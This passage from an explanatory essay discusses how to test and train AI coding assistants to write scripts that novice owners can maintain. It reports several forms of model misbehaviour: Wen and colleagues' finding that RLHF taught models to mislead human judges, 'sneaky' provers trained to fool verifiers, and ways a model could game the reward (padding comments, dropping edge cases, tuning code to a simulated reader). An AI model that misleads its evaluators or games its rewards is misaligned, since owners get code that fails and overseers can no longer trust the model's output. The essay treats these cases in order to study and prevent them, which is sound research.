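5. Delete the conversation with the assistant. Participants keep the program and its notes.
6. Change the heading in the next bank file and ask participants to get the reminders out. Once they have finished or given up, the committee asks for payment in two halves.
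7. Let chance divide the participants again. Half get a fresh assistant that can open the files. The other half have the files, the notes and a web search without AI.
8. Stop each task after an hour and run the program on a bank file that nobody has seen.

Eight weeks is a compromise. On the 65-day forgetting curve, a person would still remember 42% of what they knew. Waiting ten months would be more realistic, but more people would leave the study.

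One arm measures what owners can do alone, and the other measures what they can do with an AI assistant, which they will probably have. If the notes helped only people without an assistant, the case for writing them would be weaker. It is hard to keep people in the first arm from using AI. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a restricted chat assistant partly because people who are told to work without AI often use it anyway. Supervising the hour-long session by video call would help.

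Each task suits a different arm. The repair is more useful in the arm without an assistant, because hardly any non-programmer will manage the change to payment in two halves, and if everyone fails a task, we can't tell from it which program was easier to maintain. The change is more informative in the arm with a fresh assistant, where the repair may be too easy because the error message nearly gives the answer.

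Each participant gets four scores:

| Score | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Success | The program picks exactly the right members from the unseen bank file |
| Time | Minutes until a correct version, with the full hour for anyone who never has one |
| Damage | Wrong emails sent, files lost, and rules the program used to follow but no longer does |
| Help | Hints from a fixed list that the experimenter gives in order, and messages to the assistant |

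All four are necessary. Suppose the club has 200 members and 30 of them are late paying. One participant accepts the repair with `row.get`, sees the error disappear after six minutes and sends the reminders, so 170 people who have paid get one. Another spends 25 minutes working through the notes and emails the right 30. If the researchers had timed people only until the error message disappeared, the first participant would have scored far better.

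Before seeing any result, participants should also say whether they would send the emails. This shows how often an owner is confident in a program that is wrong, which the other scores don't measure.

### How many people it takes

The number of participants depends on the size of the difference the test should detect. In Cohen's d, which measures a difference against the spread within groups, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The usual approximation is:

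```
people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²  =  15.7 / d²

d = 0.5:   15.7 / 0.25 = 62.8,  so 63
d = 0.8:   15.7 / 0.64 = 24.5,  so 25
```

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. An exact calculation gives a sample size about one person larger per group.

These figures are for scores such as minutes. A yes-or-no score carries less information. If half the owners succeed with the usual program and 70% succeed with one written for them, the calculation becomes:

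```
(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2²  =  90.2,  so 91 per group
```

The test above has four groups, one for each combination of program type and arm, so at 63 people per group it needs 252. That is enough to compare the two kinds of program within each arm, but not to find out whether the notes help more in one arm than in the other. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in the benefit between the arms would take 126 people per group, or 504 altogether.

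Dropout increases these numbers further. Balepur and colleagues recruited 59 people and dropped five who failed attention checks, and Oertel and colleagues lost three of 38, but both experiments took place in a single session. In the longer study by Krüger and colleagues on developers' memory, 19 of 49 people answered the second round. To end up with 63 per group:

```
20% drop out:                63 / 0.80      = 78.8,   so 79
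dropout as in that study:    63 × 49 / 19   = 162.5,  so 163
```

If owners with a confusing program give up more often, those who remain will be the more capable ones, and the program will look easier to maintain than it is. Recruiting more people doesn't correct this bias, so anyone who opens the request and then disappears should count as a failure.

Differences in skill also make an effect harder to detect, because they widen the spread of times. Suppose good notes save ten minutes and times typically vary by 20 minutes within a group, so d is 0.5. If the researchers mix complete beginners with people who program a little, and the spread grows to 30 minutes, d falls to 0.33 and each group needs 142 people. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their programming one step higher on a five-point scale needed 37% less time per error, while people who had written the code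 themselves instead of with the assistant needed only 22% less.

A study needs fewer people if they have similar backgrounds, but the result then applies only to people like them. Another way to reduce the number is to predict each person's score from the opening quiz and compare the groups on the difference between actual and predicted scores. If the quiz explains 40% of the variation, each group needs 38 people instead of 63. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students' background and the kind of assistant they had explained about 40% of the variation in comprehension scores but only 5% in extension scores. Explaining 5% would reduce each group by three people, and it would be unwise to plan on a larger reduction.

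Oertel and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by having each participant work under every condition and comparing each person's results across conditions. This is hard to do in the delayed test, because an owner who has repaired one script will expect the next one to break.

A smaller budget might cover 100 people, 25 per group. A study of that size would probably detect a large effect, but if it found no difference, the notes could still have a medium effect.

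### Models as stand-in readers

A company could run a test like this once or twice for an important decision, but it couldn't recruit 252 people every time it wanted to compare two ways of writing a script. Simulated readers, models that stand in for humans when code is scored, are appealing for this reason. Two studies from 2026 show different ways to build one.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (March 2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito tested whether weaker models can use a stronger model's work. They took correct reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, and cut them off at many points. A small model then tried to finish the problem from each opening part. The small models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion. The main score is the small models' success rate averaged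 over all the cuts. If a small model solved 10% of problems with a quarter of each trace, 30% with half, 60% with three quarters and 90% with the whole trace, the score over those four cuts would be 47.5%. A second score is higher when a trace helps steadily and lower when it gives away the answer in its first line.

The study covered 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the next most accurate and ranked first for helpfulness, so a model can be accurate and still write helpful traces. Longer traces were generally more helpful.

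Roytburg and colleagues tested whether the score predicts anything else by having small models judge whether traces were right, after a larger model had planted wrong answers in some of them. On mathematics, the small models' judgments that a trace was wrong were much more reliable when the trace came from a high-scoring model (a correlation of 0.90). On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that checking a science answer requires facts that the small models don't have and can't work out from the trace.

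The same method could work for code. A small model would receive the script, the notes and a change request, and would be scored on whether the changed program passes hidden tests. This is the delayed test with a model in place of the owner. Roytburg and colleagues did not test code or human readers, and they warn that what is legible to a model may differ from what is legible to a person.

Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, published in October, don't ask a model to do anything with the code. They use its predictions as a measuring device. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability p, and the surprisal of the piece that actually follows is:

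```
surprisal = -log2(p)

p = 1/4:       2 bits
p = 1/1,024:  10 bits
```

A misleading name has higher surprisal than one that fits its surroundings. Wang and Barr combine 11 measurements in a linear formula. Five are based on surprisal, such as that of names and of the values that code assigns to them. Two measure how closely the program's names and operations are related in meaning, and four are counts, such as the length of the longest line.

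Wang and Barr tested their formula on 1,100 pieces of code that people had rated for readability, in six separate collections. When they fitted it to five collections and predicted the sixth, its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.638 on average. The correlation was 0.537 when GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, scored the code directly, and 0.528 for the three-part formula by Posnett and colleagues. GPT-6.1 Sol's correlation ranged from 0.759 on one collection to 0.206 on the ratings that Buse and Weimer gathered from students. It gave 18 out of 20 to one snippet that the students had rated 2.6 out of 5, although it had identified some of the same faults that lowered the snippet's score in Wang and Barr's formula.

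Wang and Barr also deliberately damaged good code in 13 ways, such as shortening names or deleting comments. Their formula gave the damaged version a lower score in 93.8% of the Java cases and 87.6% of the Python cases. The older formula by Posnett and colleagues did so in 33.5% and 46.0%, worse than chance. This is consistent with the treasurer's code, whose score went up when `paid` became `s`.

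This is an improvement in predicting ratings, but it does not yet predict maintenance. The raters could program, and individual raters contradict themselves. Wang and Barr used all six collections to choose the 11 measurements, so the sixth was not an entirely independent test of the formula. None of their 12 candidate measurements of comments came close to making the final 11, perhaps because comments serve such different purposes in different programs. A comment telling the treasurer that a word must match the bank's heading therefore does not directly raise the code's predicted rating.

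### Why a weaker model is not a beginner

Using a weaker model as the reader assumes that less capable readers all struggle with the same things. A small model was trained on a great deal of Python. It can explain `csv.DictReader`, and its training data probably included thousands of `KeyError` messages, an error the treasurer has never seen. But it has none of the treasurer's knowledge of the club's members, the fee and what the committee argued about.

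Their difficulties should therefore differ. These are predictions for the treasurer's script:

| Change to the script or its notes | Effect on a small model | Effect on the treasurer |
|---|---|---|
| The compact code replaces the plain loop | Almost none | Harder to find the word to edit |
| The notes no longer explain how to fix a renamed column | Little, if it can see the error and the top row of the bank's file | Large |
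| The notes no longer give the committee's decision on part payments | It may guess the rule wrongly | Little, until the treasurer forgets or a successor takes over |
| "Double-click PRACTICE" becomes a command to type | None | May stop them altogether |

Scoring with the small model would reward an assistant for the committee's decision and give it almost no credit for the repair instructions. An owner may also get discouraged and close the file, or put the job off, which a model doesn't do.

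One could instead ask a strong model to act like someone who can't program. The model would have to ignore what it knows and guess where a beginner goes wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed poorly with Buse and Weimer's students, which isn't encouraging, though Wang and Barr didn't ask it to imagine a student.

Restricting a model's actions may work better than restricting its knowledge. The simulated treasurer could open a spreadsheet, double-click a file, follow written instructions and replace a word inside quotation marks, but not write new code. It would then need the notes or the error message to lead it to the renamed column, although its knowledge of Python could still help it guess which word to replace.

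### Checking a simulated novice against real ones

Whatever its design, a simulated novice has to predict what real novices do. The delayed test would provide the data for a check:

1. Write perhaps 20 versions of a program and its notes that differ in ways that might matter to an owner.
2. Give each version to a group of real novices and record how many succeed.
3. Run the simulated novice many times on the same versions.
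4. Compare the two rankings, and look separately at pairs of versions that differ in one respect.
5. Repeat the comparison with a different kind of program, such as the photo script, without adjusting the simulated novice in between.

The fourth step should include changes like those in the table above, on which a small model and a beginner would probably disagree. Otherwise a simulated novice could score well just by rating broken programs below working ones. The last step guards against a simulated novice that its makers have tuned to one script.

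Human results are noisy, which limits how closely a simulated novice can appear to match them. If ten novices try a version that half of all novices could repair, between three and seven will succeed about 89% of the time, so two equally good versions could score 30% and 70%. To estimate the limit, the researchers can split the novices into two random halves and measure how well one half's ranking of the versions predicts the other's. A simulated novice that matches one half about as well as the other half does is as good as these data can show.

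With 20 novices for each of 20 versions, the check takes 400 people, more than the delayed test itself. It might be worthwhile if the simulated novice then replaced hundreds of tests. The researchers would have to repeat at least part of the check whenever they changed the underlying model, because a newer small model may be able to repair versions that the treasurer still can't.

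## How to train assistants to write code a novice can follow

If a simulated novice agreed well enough with real ones, a company could use it to train assistants as well as test them. Assistants learn much of their coding through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training does little to encourage anything the reward doesn't measure.

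### What the reward measures today

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. Most of the rewards in those papers depend on running the code, which scores well if it compiles and passes tests. Others measure how closely the code resembles a reference solution. The fastest-growing kind uses the preferences of people or other models, which can take readability into account.

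Some researchers also reward good style. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models with rewards from Pylint, a program that inspects Python code without running it. Pylint looks for problems such as undefined names, unused variables and needless complexity, and gives a mark out of 10, which they divided by 10 to get the reward. They concluded that three of the models solved more programming problems when trained this way than when the reward came from running tests. The method also cut training time by up to half for some models. They acknowledge that the number of problems solved doesn't capture readability or maintainability.

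The model receives all these rewards soon after it writes the code, but the treasurer's trouble starts ten months later. The compact and plain versions of the treasurer's function pass the same tests, so they earn the same reward. Adding a note that a word must match the bank's heading doesn't change any test result. Pylint checks that each function has a description, but it accepts almost any text. A person who compares two scripts in January can only guess which will be easier to repair in November.

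The method in *RLHS* (2025) may partly solve that last problem by showing evaluators a simulated future outcome before they give feedback. In three tasks where an AI acted as a consultant, models trained this way served users better than models trained on immediate feedback, and users remained satisfied. For the treasurer's script, an evaluator could watch a simulation in which the bank renames its column, then rate how well the script handled the change and how much its notes helped. The paper didn't test code, and it warns that one simple simulation may not be enough when events unfold over a long time.

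### Training on hurried approval

Rewards based on approval could also make code harder to read. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In their pilot study, people judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. To imitate human approval, the researchers gave a program 1 point if it passed the two simplest tests for its task and 0 otherwise. No person rated code during the training.

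Ten students experienced in Python judged programs the model wrote before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong judgments rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

The incorrect programs also had fewer small helper functions and more complicated branches and loops than before. The students found the logic hard to follow and relied on their own tests, which many of the faulty programs passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, it misled people far less often.

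In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and suggested that major bugs may explain many of its findings. The bugs made the training unrealistic and its reward easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The original study is therefore a plausible warning, but weak evidence that ordinary training makes code less readable.

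### A game between a writer and a checker

Training can also reward work that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. The prover should write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones when it plays the "helpful" role and wrong ones when it plays the "sneaky" role.

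Each round of training has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It trains on equal numbers of both, written by the original prover and the provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises on different problems. For each problem, chance decides whether its prompt tells it to be helpful or sneaky, and the verifier's scores determine its reward.

Both models then go back to their starting state for the next round. The only difference is that the verifier's training data now includes the latest prover's tricks.

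To calculate the reward, the researchers subtract the average verifier score for a group of solutions from each solution's score. Any solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average earns its margin if it suits the role and loses that margin if it doesn't. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions to one problem scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which average 1:

| Solution | Score minus average | Correct? | Reward if the prover is helpful | Reward if the prover is sneaky |
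|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | no | −2 | +2 |
| B | +1 | yes | +1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| D | −2 | no | −1 | −1 |

Solution C is correct, but the helpful prover gets no reward for it because it didn't convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles developed such different styles that the verifier could judge solutions by their style instead of checking the mathematics.

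Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. To test whether people benefited too, the researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct.

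For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, answered the same question in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People judged their correctness less accurately and more slowly. The researchers call the accuracy given up for checkable solutions the "legibility tax".

The verifier worked well when it had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote padded nonsense. For example, when asked the age of a girl's father, it repeatedly wrote that it would introduce useful concepts, then answered 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't get harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would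 have fixed the problems at both sizes.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the legibility tax in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment at about 20 points (60% accuracy against 80%). They tried to avoid it by splitting the prover's job between two models. They first train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. It is given the right answer, so it knows what to avoid without solving the problem.

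On 1,024 test problems, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate. A prover trained much like the one in Kirchner and colleagues' game was only 22.3% accurate. In a separate check, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

The translator preserved accuracy because it copied the answer. Kim and Lee tested no human readers, so it is unknown whether people can check its solutions more easily. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. They also mention that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may be another main cause of its low score. Both experiments used models that are now old, so there is little reason to expect the same loss of accuracy today.

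### From sums to scripts

The same division of labour would suit code. One model could write a correct script, and another could rewrite it so that the treasurer can maintain it. But several parts of the method would have to change.

A school problem has one right answer, but a script has to behave correctly on every file the bank might send, and tests cover only some of these. The translator has to keep the script's behaviour the same, so the training could run the solver's script and the translator's on thousands of invented bank files and compare the lists of people each would email. This would catch a translation that changed the rules, but not a mistake the translator copied from the solver.

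The translator would also need permission to add things like a practice mode, a check that stops the script, or a clearer error message. These all change what the program does, so the comparison should cover only who gets an email.

The biggest difference is the verifier's task. Kirchner and colleagues measured whether people could tell a right solution from a wrong one, and they point out that this is only one way to measure legibility. An owner also has to operate, change and repair the program, so a verifier for the treasurer's script would have to attempt those jobs, not just score the script.

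A model in the sneaky role would write scripts that look fine but email the wrong people, like the version with `row.get`. These scripts would be useful for training a checker. But in Kirchner and colleagues' main experiment, the same model played both the sneaky and helpful roles. A company would probably prefer to train the helpful model separately and keep the one that has practised the sneaky role away from its customers.

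### Steering a model from the inside

Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, change a model's coding style without retraining it. They started with pairs of programs that do the same job but differ in the number of comments, the clarity of names, or the cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of branches and loops). They fed both programs in each pair to the model and recorded the difference in its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer.

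From these differences they extracted one direction for each property, and made the three directions perpendicular so that they would interfere less with each other. While the model runs, they add the directions to its activations:

```
new activations = activations + c1 × comments
                              + c2 × names
                              + c3 × low complexity
```

The strengths c1, c2 and c3 can differ for each user. This fits Gao and colleagues' view that novices may want more explicit comments, while experienced developers may prefer concise names and simple logic.

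Correctness declined as steering strength increased. At the settings Gao and colleagues chose, it fell by between 0.28% and 0.95% in the three models they tested. They measured correctness by asking the model to pick the correct program from several options, and readability mainly by asking it yes-or-no questions about code, such as whether the code had many comments. They also checked that steering made the model more likely to produce the readable version of a program. They did not test readability with human readers.

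The example pairs show why these properties may not help the treasurer. For a function that reverses the words in a sentence, the added comment only restates the line below it. The low-complexity version does the whole job in one line, while the high-complexity version uses a plain loop. Steering toward low complexity could therefore lead the model to write a compact version of the treasurer's function, which would probably be harder for the treasurer to follow. A developer could raise the strengths for comments and names and leave complexity alone, but steering can't add a fact about the bank that the model doesn't have.

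### A reward for the owner's next change

The reward below is this reference's own sketch, and nobody appears to have trained a model on it:

```
if any test fails:   reward = 0
otherwise:           reward = chance of a later change - 0.01 × lines
```

Training estimates the chance that a later change will succeed by giving a simulated novice the finished script, its notes, and a change request that the writing model never saw. For example, the bank might have renamed a column, or the fee might have gone up to 65 euros. The estimate is the share of attempts in which the novice's new version passes hidden tests. The penalty for each line represents the time it takes to read.

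*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) comes closest to this idea. It scores a way of dividing a program into parts by how easily people can then repair the program. The researchers collected pairs of divisions, each with a written explanation of why one had made the program easier to repair, and used them to train models to criticise, improve and rank new divisions.

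The table below applies the sketch to the renamed column, using assumed chances for two kinds of reader. The third row is the compact version plus one comment explaining that the quoted words must match the headings in the bank's file.

| Version | Lines | Novice's chance | Reward | Expert's chance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 4 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Plain | 11 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
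| Compact with the comment | 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The plain version is better than the compact one for the novice. The compact version is better for the expert, because the plain version barely improves the chance of success and is seven lines longer. Adding the comment to the compact version helps the novice more than switching to the plain version does, and leaves the expert no worse off overall. With the same comment, the plain version would need a chance of success above 0.82 to beat the commented compact version.

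The penalty per line matters as much as the reader. If it were 0.03 instead of 0.01, the compact version would win even for the novice, by 0.18 to 0.17. The penalty should be based on measurements of how long real owners take to read extra lines, but the 0.01 used here is a guess.

Trainers also have to tell the model who the owner is. Otherwise, the model has to choose either the compact or the plain version for everybody. The novice gains 0.13 from the plain version and the expert loses 0.06, so the compact version has the higher average reward if fewer than about 32% of requests come from novices. A company whose customers are mostly programmers could end up with an assistant that writes for programmers, even though its reward included novices.

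Failing a test gives zero, however readable the code is. Masud and colleagues recommend this kind of gate over a weighted sum, in which a good score on one thing can make up for a failure on another. Suppose half of the reward were the share of tests passed and half the novice's chance. A script that ignores the payment deadline might pass nine tests out of ten and be easy to change, with a chance of 0.6. A correct script might have a chance of 0.4:

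```
ignores the deadline:  0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75
correct:               0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70
```

The sum favours the script that sends reminders too early, while the gate gives it nothing.

Under this sketch, a correct 20-line script that the novice can successfully change in only 10% of attempts would score −0.10, which is worse than failing the tests. Adding 1 to the reward of every script that passes would fix this, as long as the scripts are short enough.

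The estimate is also noisy. With 16 attempts for each version, the sketch would rank the compact version above the plain one about 26% of the time, although the plain one is better for the novice by assumption. With 100 attempts this falls to about 2%, but each attempt runs a model on a whole maintenance task, which takes much more compute than training on tests alone.

### How a model could exploit the reward

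Training tends to find any way of scoring well, including ones that nobody intended. Kirchner and colleagues saw this when they rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier. They trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Repeating the game with an improved verifier generally delayed the collapse, but they found no significant gain in how well people could judge the solutions. The sketch could go wrong in at least three ways:

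- **Comment padding.** The model could fill the script with comments that answer every request it expects, such as how to change the fee to each of ten amounts. The price per line discourages this only if the comments take up many lines, so the price should count words as well. As a check, the training could delete comments one at a time and see whether the novice's success falls. If it doesn't, the comment was padding.
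- **Dropped edge cases.** A script is easier to change if it does less. The model could leave out the check on the deadline, or the check that stops the script when no payment matches a member, if no test covers them. The check is to use tests that the model never sees and to compare the script with one written only for correctness, on invented bank files that include refunds, blank rows and missing headings.
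- **Code tuned to the simulated reader.** The model could learn phrases or layouts that help one particular small model and do nothing for a person. To detect this, the developers could keep a second simulated reader, built on a different model, out of the training. If the reward keeps rising while the second reader's success stays flat, they should stop. They would still need to test some of the scripts on real novices at intervals, because two models may share a weakness that people don't have.

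Masud and colleagues suggest similar precautions for any reward that stands in for the real goal. They recommend reporting how well the reward's rankings agree with a trusted measure's, watching for rewards that rise while results don't improve, and removing each part of the reward in turn to see what it contributes.

### Cheaper routes

A company can change what novices get without new training:

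| Route | What it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A few sentences in the request, the project's files or the product's settings | Owners rarely know what to ask for |
| Stored user profile | An assistant that remembers earlier conversations | It describes the person typing, who may not be the next owner |
| Rewriting pass | A second request that adapts a working script for a named owner | It may change behaviour or delete useful comments |

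Instructions take almost no effort to add, and the club's four lines in CLAUDE.md would probably improve the treasurer's script more than any general request for readable code. Ye and colleagues found that wording had only a limited effect, but they measured it with an automatic score. A company could put the instructions in its product so that owners wouldn't have to know about them.

A stored profile can supply the missing information about the reader, but it works best with instructions because it doesn't specify what that reader needs.

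The rewriting pass is an untrained version of Kim and Lee's translator. Peitek and colleagues found that a model asked only for better readability tends to remove comments, so the request needs to be specific. It would name the treasurer, list the facts to keep and forbid any change to who gets an email. The tool could then rerun the original tests and compare both versions on invented bank files. This roughly doubles the cost of writing a script, which is still very little for eight lines.

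These methods also provide a baseline for training. If instructions and a rewriting pass helped novices as much as a trained model did in the delayed test, the special reward would not be worth its cost and risks. Training might still be better at finding ways to help that nobody thought to put in an instruction.

A company could also combine the two approaches by running the rewriting pass on many scripts, keeping the versions that pass every test and that simulated novices can change, and training the assistant to write those versions directly. The assistant would learn from a fixed set of examples, so it would have fewer opportunities to exploit the simulated novices, and people could inspect a sample before training.
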